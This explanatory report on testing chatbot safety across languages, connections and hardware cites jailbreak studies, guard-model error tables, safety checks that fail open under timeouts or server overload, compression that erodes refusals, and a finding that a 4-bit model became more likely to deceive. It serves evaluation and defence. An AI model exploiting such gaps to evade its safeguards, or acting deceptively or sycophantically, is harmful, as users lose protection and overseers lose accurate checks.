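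The 22 configurations come from only three model families, so they aren't independent findings. They consist of all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok's configurations gave unsafe replies to 22.0% of the English prompts but only 12.3% of the Bengali ones. This difference isn't mainly due to Grok failing to understand Bengali, because the researchers found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of replies. GPT models more often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

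When Zhang and colleagues repeated the work with a second set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones in that group. Which language looks worst can therefore depend on the prompts as well as the model.

To separate the causes of failure, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, which examiners use to distinguish a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the model is the pupil, a harmful request is the question and a safe reply is the right answer. The chance of a safe reply rises with the model's general safety, adjusted for how that model does in the language, and falls with the difficulty of the request. That difficulty combines how hard the request is in English, how much harder all requests are in the other language, and any extra difficulty of this particular request in that language.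 The researchers used forty requests whose results vary little between languages to keep the scale comparable across languages, and they assumed that the extra difficulty is close to zero for most requests.

An ordinary failure rate combines problems that affect a whole language with problems specific to certain requests. Separating them helps a team choose between more safety training in the whole language and attention to a few kinds of request. Requests with large extra difficulty often concerned theft or weapons, and they made up a greater share of the test in Javanese and Swahili than in the other languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in extra difficulty, but bad translations probably caused some of the most extreme cases. In one, a prompt about hot-wiring a car had become a question about warming a car, so the test could record a failure when a model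 gave a harmless answer.

The method can also make predictions about a new language. When the researchers withheld one language, the method still ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. That could help a team decide which requests to test first in Kazakh. But the method only produces a ranking, and the formula for R requires a failure rate, so someone still has to run the test.

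The three studies disagree partly because their designs differ. Aziz and colleagues used small models and included languages with very little web text, and some studies counted refusals while others counted acceptable or unsafe replies. But results also differ widely within a single language. In Swahili, Gemma-2-9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5-7B refused 22.9%. The two models in the joint test differed by up to 31 percentage points in Swahili, depending on the type of harm. Grok was safer in Swahili than in English, while GPT models were often least safe in Swahili. A team therefore has to measure its own system, because no general failure rate for Swahili exists to put into the formula.

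The same change in language mix can have opposite effects on different models. Suppose one conversation in a thousand contains a harmful request, and a tenth of all conversations move from a high-resource language to a low-resource one. At Qwen's average rates, the model would fail to refuse 201 harmful requests per million conversations, up from 144. At Grok's rates, with a move from English to Bengali, unsafe replies would fall from 220 to 210 per million.

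Harmful requests are only one source of failure, and probably not the main one for most products. None of the three studies measured how often a model gives bad advice when a parent asks in Amharic about a child's fever. A team whose users mostly ask ordinary questions also needs to test those questions in each language.

### Automated judges make different mistakes in different languages

1.9 million replies are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model judge them. In the joint test, people who checked the judge's verdicts disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English and Swahili, they disagreed with no more than 5%. So a judge may be unreliable even in a language with plenty of text on the web.

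The judge's errors most commonly involved replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted these replies because of the warning. Errors like this make a system look safer than it is, by an amount that varies with the language.

A judge that catches fewer bad replies in one language than in another could mislead a team after launch. In an invented example, a chatbot fails in 10% of test conversations in both English and Japanese. The judge wrongly flags 2% of good replies in both languages, but it catches 95% of bad replies in English and only 60% in Japanese.

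| | English | Japanese | Overall, 80% English | Overall, 45% English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rate according to the judge | 11.3% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 9.4% |

As Japanese use grows, the team's measured failure rate falls from 10.6% to 9.4%, although nothing has improved. The correction for an age-prediction system's errors also works here, and gives a failure rate of 10% in both languages. To use it, the team must have fluent speakers of each language check a sample of the judge's verdicts, because the judge's two error rates can differ between languages. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends validating automated judges separately in each language.

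Zhang and colleagues report better agreement, with their judge matching human checkers on 93.2% to 96.6% of 300 replies. They used a different judge, which may be more accurate. But 300 replies across ten languages is only 30 per language, too few to reveal a fault confined to one language. The checkers also relied on Google Translate for most of the non-English languages.

Human verdicts aren't a perfect standard either, because what counts as a failure can depend on the country as well as the language. Canada's institute had its Cantonese replies assessed in the context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that one copyright prompt no longer made sense because it concerned *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright had already expired.

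### What guard models block and what they miss

A guard model can fail the speakers of a language by blocking harmless messages (over-flagging) or by letting harmful ones through (under-protection). Sabadin and colleagues measured both failures in five open moderation systems across eleven languages, none of them low-resource. The systems were a list of offensive words, a classifier trained to spot toxic posts, two sizes of the guard model Qwen3Guard, and the guard model PolyGuard.

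The test for over-flagging used harmless posts that resemble hate speech, such as a post that quotes an insult to condemn it. The test for under-protection used hateful posts that contain no slurs or swearing. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmless posts that the system flagged, followed by the share of hateful posts that it missed.

| System | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
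|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

The word list flags none of the Hindi posts, harmless or hateful, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual Hindi script, and can't match words written in Latin letters. A team that tracked only users' complaints about blocked messages would wrongly conclude that the list was fair to Hindi speakers and worked best in their language.

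If a team upgrades its guard model because the average score has risen, Arabic speakers could end up with less protection than before. The large Qwen3Guard misses less hate than the small one in English but more in Arabic and Hindi. In Arabic, this is partly because it flags fewer posts overall, both hateful and harmless. The large model is clearly better than the small one at telling hateful posts from harmless ones in nine of the eleven languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi.

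PolyGuard flags more harmless posts in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more hate in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi. Lowering its threshold would catch more hate but block even more harmless posts. Fixing both problems requires a model that is better at Arabic.

Sabadin and colleagues show that the difference between the best and worst languages in such a table can mislead, because chance alone produces a difference even when the system works equally well in every language. If a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, and a team tested it on 100 examples per language, the worst language would on average look 9.2 percentage points worse than the best. With 400 examples per language, the average difference would still be 4.6 points. Adding more languages makes it larger.

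To correct for this, they shuffle the results between languages many times and measure how large a gap arises by chance. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 from shuffling, so its performance does differ between languages. The gap in over-flagging was 11.2 points, compared with 11.6 from shuffling, which is no evidence of a difference. The chance gaps are this large because test posts built from the same template tend to pass or fail together. A small gap can also mean that a model performs about equally badly in every language, as PolyGuard does when it flags well over half of the harmless posts in each one.

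The three guard models were built to screen requests to chatbots, not posts on social media, so their error rates in a chatbot could be quite different. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops software to detect harmful behaviour online, and they argue in the paper for detection by behaviour rather than vocabulary. They tested none of Tuteliq's products, and the figures in the table don't depend on that argument.

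### Burmese on Facebook

Facebook's growth in Myanmar is the best-known case of a company gaining millions of users in a language that its safety systems barely covered. In 2009, less than 1% of the country's 50 million people had a smartphone or internet access at home. The country opened up in 2011, and by January 2018 about 20 million people were using Facebook, 29% more than a year earlier. These figures come from *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy BSR. There were as many Facebook users as internet users, and most new phones came with the app already installed.

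Some people used Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. About 700,000 Rohingya fled the country in a year of ethnic violence and military attacks, and United Nations investigators called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate", according to The Star's *Facebook removes Burmese translation feature after Reuters report* (2018). Facebook withdrew its tool for translating Burmese posts because the translations were bizarre. In August 2018, Reuters' *Inside Facebook’s Myanmar Operation* (2018) described more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims that reporters had found on Facebook.

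Civil society groups had been raising concerns with Facebook since 2012, according to BSR. In *Update on Myanmar*, Su (2018), a product manager at Facebook, admitted that the company had been "too slow". Facebook had employed Burmese-speaking reviewers for several years, but people rarely reported posts in Burmese. Su blamed the reporting tools, users' unfamiliarity with the rules, and the fonts on their phones.

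Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese text, when nearly all software elsewhere used the international standard, Unicode. Zawgyi had spread partly because phone companies quickly needed a convenient option after Cyclone Nargis, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode*. Text in one encoding looks garbled on a phone set up for the other, so people with Zawgyi phones could not properly read Facebook's Unicode help pages, including the instructions for reporting a post.

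Zawgyi also made it harder for software to detect hate speech. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion*, an account by its engineers, explains that both encodings use the same range of numeric codes for different characters, so the codes alone don't reveal which encoding a writer used. Zawgyi can also store one word in several ways that look identical on screen. A classifier trained to recognise a slur in one form could easily miss it in another.

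Facebook's engineers trained a model on posts whose encoding they knew, so that it could estimate the encoding of new ones. From about 2018, Facebook used it to convert all Burmese text to Unicode before the classifiers processed it. For readers, the app drew a test string on the phone and measured its width to determine which encoding the phone used. Facebook then converted posts to that encoding. The model was less accurate on short messages, which are very common on Facebook.

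A team could have missed this problem if its assumption register listed languages and devices in separate rows. Facebook was available in Burmese, and the phones ran the app well. The failure came from the combination of Burmese text and a Zawgyi phone, so a team needs to measure that combination as a separate group.

In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar before anyone reported it. By the third quarter of 2018, the share had risen to 63% of about 64,000 items, according to Facebook (2018). But the share covers only posts that Facebook acted on, so it doesn't show how much hate speech nobody caught. It would also rise if users stopped reporting. Su had described reports in Burmese as rare, so the measure was a poor one to rely on in Myanmar.

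Meta's *Impact Assessment for Myanmar* repeats BSR's conclusion that Facebook had not done enough before 2018 to keep people from using its platform to incite violence. Better classifiers would not have stopped the army, and BSR cautioned against overestimating Facebook's role because the duty to protect people's rights lay with the state.

Myanmar's government scheduled a national move to Unicode for 2019, and its ministries had switched by that April (Global Voices, *Unified under one font system as Myanmar prepares to migrate from Zawgyi*, 2019). According to a petition-site post by Saw Aung Myin (2025), Facebook announced in June 2025 that it would stop converting posts between Zawgyi and Unicode for readers. The post is thin evidence, and it doesn't establish whether Facebook still converts text before running its classifiers on it.

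After the military coup of February 2021, Facebook (2021) said it was treating Myanmar as an emergency and had staff, including Myanmar nationals, working around the clock. Human Rights Myanmar's *a year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* reports that little independent evidence has appeared since then on whether the platforms' reforms made any difference. Many of the local groups that used to monitor hate speech closed or changed their priorities after the coup, and funding for such work declined.

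## What happens when the connection is slow, intermittent or absent?

A message to a chatbot usually crosses more than one connection. It travels from the phone to the company's servers, then between the components that write and check the reply, which may sit in one data centre or belong to different companies. A weak mobile signal affects only the link between the phone and the servers. If the model and its filters all run on the servers, the user waits longer, but every reply still goes through the filters. The safeguards are at risk when an unreliable connection separates them from the model, for example when the model runs on the phone and the filter runs on a server.

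A dropped connection can also make a safe answer unsafe. Chatbots usually send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it. If the signal fails partway through, a parent may see how much medicine to give but not the next sentence, which warns that the medicine shouldn't be given to babies. A test that scores only complete replies would count this one as safe.

### When a safety check times out

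Developers often put safety checks in a separate component. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for running language models, offers one that sits between users and models. It chooses which model answers and screens for personal data and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Any such component can be slow or fail, so programmers set a timeout, the longest the system will wait for it.

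They also have to decide what happens when the time runs out. A system that fails open sends the reply unchecked, and a system that fails closed withholds it. Suppose a model writes a harmful reply in a fraction $u$ of conversations, the filter catches a fraction $c$ of those replies, and a fraction $q$ of checks time out. If timeouts have nothing to do with the content, the share of conversations in which a harmful reply reaches the user is

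$$R_{\text{open}}=u\,[1-c(1-q)] \qquad\qquad R_{\text{closed}}=u\,(1-c)(1-q)$$

The table uses invented values of 1% for $u$ and 90% for $c$, and counts outcomes per 100,000 conversations.

| Checks that time out | Harmful replies if the system fails open | Harmful replies if it fails closed | Replies withheld because of a timeout if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 145 | 95 | 5,000 |
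| 20% | 280 | 80 | 20,000 |

Failing closed reduces the number of harmful replies, but only because fewer people get a reply. If the chatbot gives health advice, some of the 5,000 people who get no reply may have asked about chest pain. A team that counts a missing answer as a failure would put the failure rate at about 5%, not 0.095%. The app can partly avoid this tradeoff by showing a short message that clinicians approved in advance, which needs no check at the time.

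Timeouts probably depend on the content, because a long reply takes longer to check. Suppose a system generates 140,000 replies, 1% of them harmful, and sends a reply unchecked if its check times out. If 5% of checks time out, and 4% of the replies involved are harmful, the system will let through 280 harmful replies. That is as many as if 20% of all checks had timed out at random.

Moving the guard model closer to the main model removes one cause of timeouts. *Prism Safety 1 Micro*, for example, is small enough to run on consumer hardware and is meant to screen messages without a second trip over the network. But a smaller guard model may catch less. If a local one catches 80% of harmful replies and never times out, while a remote one catches 90% when it answers, the local one catches more overall only if more than one in nine remote checks time out. This assumes the system fails open, meaning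 it lets replies through unchecked when a check times out.

### When the server is too busy

A check can also fail because the server is overloaded, even when every user has an excellent connection. In late 2026 the AI company Reflection AI worked on a test of this with the team behind SGLang, an open-source framework for running models (LMSYS, *Announcing SGLang v1.0*, 2026). *Where Live AI Apps Break* (2026), the notes to an AI in Testing Daily podcast episode, summarizes the results. With 64 people using the server at once, its standard way of clearing memory caused it to drop 18.38% of safety checks. With protected memory, the server missed no checks in six hours while producing 59.95 million tokens, the word fragments in which models write.

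At the invented values of $u$ and $c$, losing 18.38% of checks would raise harmful replies from 100 to 265 per 100,000 conversations if the system failed open and sent unchecked replies. The podcast's summary does not specify whether the server sent or withheld them. The 18.38% comes from one set-up, so it isn't an estimate for any commercial chatbot, but it does show that a filter can perform perfectly on one message at a time and still miss many when the server is busy.

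This test measured server load, not network quality. An overloaded server and a bad network look the same to a user, because in both cases the reply is late or never comes. A team can tell them apart by recording times on both the phone and the server. If a reply took 14 seconds to arrive and the server took one second to produce it, the network took the other 13. Overload also tends to affect users everywhere at the busiest hours, whereas a network fault tends to affect one region or one phone company's customers. The distinction matters because extra servers won't help someone with a weak signal.

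A network fault can cause an overload. Many apps resend a message when no reply arrives. If each app tries three more times, a server that answers none of them receives four times its usual traffic. After an outage, thousands of phones may also reconnect and send their waiting messages at once.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Too many simultaneous requests can overwhelm people as well as servers. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped mid-journey, and some stood in the road with their hazard lights flashing.

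Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the delays during the power cut to a backlog of confirmation requests, rather than to a lost data connection or software that couldn't handle dark traffic lights. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited in the road for an answer.

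The assumption that failed was about how many confirmation requests would arrive at once. Dark traffic signals triggered the requests, and Waymo's account mentions no network failure. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, when its operation was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Suppose cars normally send five requests a minute and staff can answer 20. If a power cut raises the requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait half an hour. The staff have four times the capacity they need on an ordinary day, but that is enough only if cars run into trouble independently of one another, and a power cut gives many cars the same trouble at once.

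The robotaxis also blocked one another, according to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre. Someone might have to free particular cars before others could move, which is hard if the remote-assistance system handles each car as a separate case. Stopping until a person answers may be a reasonable fallback for one car on a quiet road, but many cars doing so on already jammed streets can hold up fire engines.

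The evidence for the cause comes mainly from Waymo. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) and Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, both draw on the company's statement, so neither independently confirms its explanation. Waymo's account leaves out how many requests the cars made and how long they waited. Without the number of crossings that went badly, readers can't calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful ones.

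During the outage, Waymo paused its service, directed cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the software with information about regional power cuts, so that cars would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Fewer confirmation requests shorten the queues but also reduce human checks. The effect on safety depends on how often those checks used to prevent mistakes, and Waymo gave no figure.

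A chatbot that passes difficult conversations to people has the same weakness. The invented health assistant, for example, refers under-18s to a nurse helpline. A popular video about a dangerous challenge could send hundreds of teenagers there in one evening, so the assistant's register needs a row for how many referrals the nurses can handle per hour.

### When a model on the phone takes over

Some apps keep a small model on the phone and use it when they can't reach the server. The user still gets an answer, but it comes from a weaker model, and compression may have changed how that model behaves. The app also can't reach the server's filters, current medical guidance or any human helper. Its tested failure rate therefore applies offline only if the developer also tested the app offline.

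Little published research measures how losing the connection affects a language model app's failure rate. A useful experiment would send the same requests to one app with and without a connection and compare the failure rates. Until developers publish such comparisons, any estimate of the difference is a guess. A developer's documentation can at least show which model answers online and offline, which filters check the request and the reply in each case, and whether the user can see that the app has switched.

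Developers can then treat offline use as a separate group in the formula for R. Suppose the failure rate is 0.8% online and 4% offline, and 2% of all conversations happen offline. R is then 0.864%, barely above the online rate. In a mountain district where a quarter of conversations are offline, R is 1.6%. The developer's average would stay almost the same even if the app were twice as likely to fail in that district as elsewhere.

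A phone that is rarely online also receives safety updates late. OpenAI could replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o with the earlier one in about 24 hours because the model ran on the company's servers. A developer can't replace a model stored on a phone until the phone connects.

Suppose that 90% of phones connect every day, and that each of the others has a one-in-thirty chance of connecting on any given day. A week after the developer releases a fix, 7.9% of all phones still lack it, falling to 3.6% after 30 days and 0.5% after 90. These figures understate the share of offline conversations affected, because the phones that seldom connect use the local model most. If they account for 80% of offline conversations, about 63% of offline conversations still run on the faulty version after a week.

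The developer could give the local model an expiry date, so that a phone that hasn't been updated for 30 days shows only stored emergency advice. This limits how long a known fault can last, but it takes the assistant away from people who may have nothing else to consult. An expiry date makes most sense for advice that goes out of date or does serious harm when wrong, such as drug doses.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

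Google's trial of an eye-screening system in Thailand is a well-documented case of medical AI being used over poor connections. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

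*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how the clinics worked without Google's system. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to a specialist in batches covering several weeks. The specialist usually replied within one to two weeks. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking pictures by instant message and usually got an answer in days, sometimes in hours. Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

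That promise depended on clear photographs and a connection fast enough to upload them to Google's servers. The researchers visited 11 clinics over eight months and found problems with both. Nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images for low quality. Rejecting them was a kind of failing closed, meant to protect the system's accuracy. But the patient then had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work.

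The rejections were due to the quality of the photographs. Slow connections caused a separate problem, because several clinics had to wait for their uploads. According to MIT Technology Review, one nurse complained that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that staff had screened only ten in the first two hours.

A slow upload can affect who gets screened without making the model less accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system identified 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked every image as a safeguard. Both figures leave out anyone who goes home before being screened.

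If a fraction $k$ of patients complete a screening procedure that detects a fraction $s$ of cases, it finds a fraction $k \times s$ of the cases among everyone who came. The system's advantage disappears if its completion rate falls below 84.8/91.4, or about 93%, of the completion rate when specialists read the images. For every 100 people who would complete the specialists' procedure, the system would lose its advantage if a slow connection stopped eight from completing its own. Some patients also drop out when specialists' results are slow, because they never come back for them. But Yuan and Lee (2022), in their commentary on the trial, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, call it "implied but unproven" that immediate results make patients more likely to attend their referrals.

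Delays and rejections can also tempt people to work around a safeguard. MIT Technology Review reports that nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit rejected images. Retaking a photograph is harmless, but editing one until the software accepts it could defeat the purpose of the quality check. The magazine mentions complaints about the slow internet but doesn't report patients turning to a less safe test, so the case is only indirect evidence that delay drives people to riskier alternatives. The temptation may be greater with a chatbot, because someone tired of waiting for a hospital's approved assistant can open a general one in seconds.

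During the trial, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' medical records, and a bad photograph no longer led automatically to a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a journey but did not speed up slow uploads. Yuan and Lee list slow internet among the problems that still had no validated solution in 2022.

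Google went on to use the system more widely, and it has screened over 200,000 patients in places ranging from European cities to rural India, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. Google Research reports that patients in later partnerships have received a diagnosis in as little as two minutes, but a clinic with a poor connection would need to know how long the slowest results take.

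### Testing with a bad connection

A team can find many of these problems before launch by deliberately slowing or interrupting the connection. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way, but published results for language models are scarce. The load test of SGLang comes closest, but it measured the effects of a busy server rather than a poor connection. Developers will therefore usually have to produce their own evidence.

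For the invented health assistant, the team could prepare 300 harmful requests that the filter blocks under normal conditions and 300 ordinary questions about symptoms. It would then send all 600 under each of the following faults.

| Fault | What should happen | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delays of 1, 5 and 20 seconds between phone and server | The app shows that it is waiting, then shows emergency advice after 15 seconds | The screen stays blank after 15 seconds |
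| The same delays between the model and the guard model | The reply waits for the check, or the app shows an approved message | A reply appears before the check finishes |
| Loss of 1%, 5% and 20% of packets, the small units in which networks carry data | The whole reply arrives, perhaps late | Part of the reply is missing and the app gives no warning |
| Disconnection halfway through a reply | The app marks the reply as incomplete | Half a set of dosage instructions looks like a full set |
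| Disconnection before the question | The local model answers with a local filter in place, or the app shows emergency advice | The local model answers a harmful request that the server would have blocked |
| Thirty days without a connection | The local model expires | The app keeps using it |
| Thousands of simulated phones reconnecting at once | Every check finishes, perhaps slowly | The server skips any check |

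Phones and servers normally resend lost packets, so moderate loss should appear as delay rather than missing words. The team needs to add faults to both the phone's connection and the connection to the guard model, because a tester who only switches a phone to flight mode won't find out what happens when the guard model stops responding.

For each request, the team should record which model and version answered, whether the guard model returned a verdict, how long the reply took and what appeared on the screen. A log entry showing that a check started doesn't prove that it finished, so the team needs to record the verdict too. It needs a record of the screen because an app can handle a fault correctly internally and still leave the user looking at a loading spinner.

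If none of the 300 harmful requests gets through under a given fault, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar requests would. (If the true rate were 1%, the chance of none getting through in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.) This assumes the attempts are independent. If a single overload affects them all, the 300 requests may amount to only one trial, so the team should repeat the load test on several occasions.

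After launch, the team can compare the delays in its tests with those that real phones record, counting failed attempts as well as slow ones. If the slowest 1% of replies take more than 40 seconds and the tests only included delays of up to 20, the tests did not cover the people waiting for those replies. The team should also compare delays and failures separately for each mobile network. If a network that carries 4% of questions failed to deliver a tenth of its answers, the overall success rate would drop by only 0.4 percentage points. The system would still meet the register's 99.5% target if nearly everything else worked.

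## Does the system behave the same on every device and chip?

A reply depends on two sets of hardware. The user's device captures the question with a keyboard, microphone or camera, and presents the answer. The model usually runs on chips in a data centre, although a phone with an on-device model does both jobs. Either set of hardware can change while the model's name stays the same, so a test result recorded under that name may describe a system that few people still use.

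### Cameras, microphones and screens

Phone camera software brightens dark areas, smooths skin, sharpens edges and compresses the file, and manufacturers do this differently. If someone photographs a mole for the invented health assistant, one phone may smooth away the ragged border that a doctor would look for. A microphone's noise suppression can also remove a quiet background voice or the wheeze between a patient's words. An update to the phone's software can change this processing, and the assistant's failure rate among owners of that phone may then change even though the assistant's developer has altered nothing.

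To measure the effect, a team could photograph the same 200 moles with each type of phone and compare the assistant's answers mole by mole. It should also photograph each mole twice with the same phone, because two pictures from one phone never match exactly. The lighting should resemble real use, since poor light was a problem in the Thai eye clinics.

Devices also change what reaches the user. Suppose the assistant writes 300 words about a painkiller and ends by warning people with kidney disease not to take it. A laptop shows the whole reply, but a phone shows the warning only to people who scroll down. A watch may cut the text off after 30 words. A smart speaker needs about two minutes to read the reply aloud, and the listener may leave the room before it reaches the warning.

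The model's text is identical in all four cases, so a test that scores the text gives all four devices the same failure rate. If 3% of replies on the speaker end with an essential warning, and half of listeners miss it, the true failure rate on the speaker is 1.5 percentage points higher than the measured rate. The team would find this only by scoring screenshots and audio recordings. Putting the warning first would fix much of the problem.

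### How quantisation works

Phones have much less memory than servers, so developers usually shrink a model before putting it on a phone. The common method is quantisation, which stores the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, at lower precision. A model with three billion weights takes about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A typical 4-bit copy takes about 1.7 gigabytes, including the extra data needed to decode each group of weights.

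Four bits can represent only 16 values. If the weights in a group range from −0.75 to 0.75, the copy can store −0.75, −0.65, −0.55 and so on, and it rounds every weight to the nearest of these. In this toy example, a model adds three weights and refuses a request if the total is above zero.

| | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Second weight | −0.42 | −0.45 |
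| Third weight | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Result | Refuses | Complies |

No weight moved by more than 0.03, but all three moved in the same direction, and the original total was close to zero. An 8-bit copy can store each weight as one of 256 values, so its three errors could add up to no more than 0.009, which is too little to change the result. In a real model, many thousands of errors partly cancel out, so most answers stay the same. The requests that the original only just refused are the most likely to get a different answer.

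### What quantisation does to refusals

Compressing a model can make it less safe without making its text worse, but developers often check only text quality and assume the model is still safe. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested this assumption on 45 compressed copies of six small models. In nine of them, text quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original's, while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. The largest drop was in a copy of the smallest Llama 3.2 model. Its quality score rose by 8.5 points, so a team that checked only quality would have chosen it over the original.

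Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods. In copies that used another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, refusals changed by less than three points, as scored by a language model. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor predictor of safety.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models of three to four billion weights with their 4-bit copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts in its original form and 34.8% as a 4-bit copy. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so its lower compliance did not reflect better judgement. Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction, but only when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply. The 4-bit copy then continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, up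 from 18.0% for the original. The increase appeared larger when measured with human labels, between 6 and 33 points. The third model showed no significant change.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, changed the models' behaviour in both directions, and the changes averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error reversed the change in behaviour, and halving the errors produced a smaller change in the original direction. The effect therefore comes from the specific pattern of rounding errors in each file, so a team has to test the file it ships.

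*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that 4-bit quantisation made a model more likely to deceive and to comply with unsafe requests. It also reports that the behaviours it measured deteriorated independently, so a test of refusals can't show whether a model is still honest.

Some settings change a model's behaviour without changing the model file. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results about the conversation in a KV cache, which software can quantise to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates for 320 harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8% with an uncompressed cache, 73.1% with a 4-bit cache and 13.4% with a 2-bit cache. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate had already fallen at 3 bits, from 51.9% to 32.8%. The health assistant's register records an identifier for the model file, which would be the same at every cache setting. The register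 needs to record the cache setting too, especially if the app uses a lower-bit cache on phones with little memory.

It's less clear whether quantisation does more damage in some languages than in others. Kadadekar's safety tests used only English prompts. But Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages often fall short of the level at which a model refuses. Those that reach it may do so narrowly, and Kaya cites earlier work showing that 4-bit rounding breaks the weakest refusals. A compressed model might therefore lose more of its refusals in Burmese than in English, though this is only a prediction. The possibility matters because people with cheap phones are the most likely to get a small copy, and may also be the most likely to speak a language the developer never tested. As with Zawgyi phones in Myanmar, the team needs to measure how the device and language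 affect the system together.

### Anthropic's three server faults

A model on a company's own servers can change too. In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got noticeably worse answers, although the models' names had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three faults in the systems that ran the models. Anthropic uses three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own optimisations.

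The first fault, which began on 5 August, misrouted some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens of text. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect that many people: if 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. But the routing was "sticky", so once a wrong server had answered someone, it was likely to answer their follow-up messages too. Some people therefore got a long run of bad answers while others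 noticed nothing. The share of misrouted messages also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% for customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The second fault was a misconfiguration on 25 August that made TPU servers occasionally give a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

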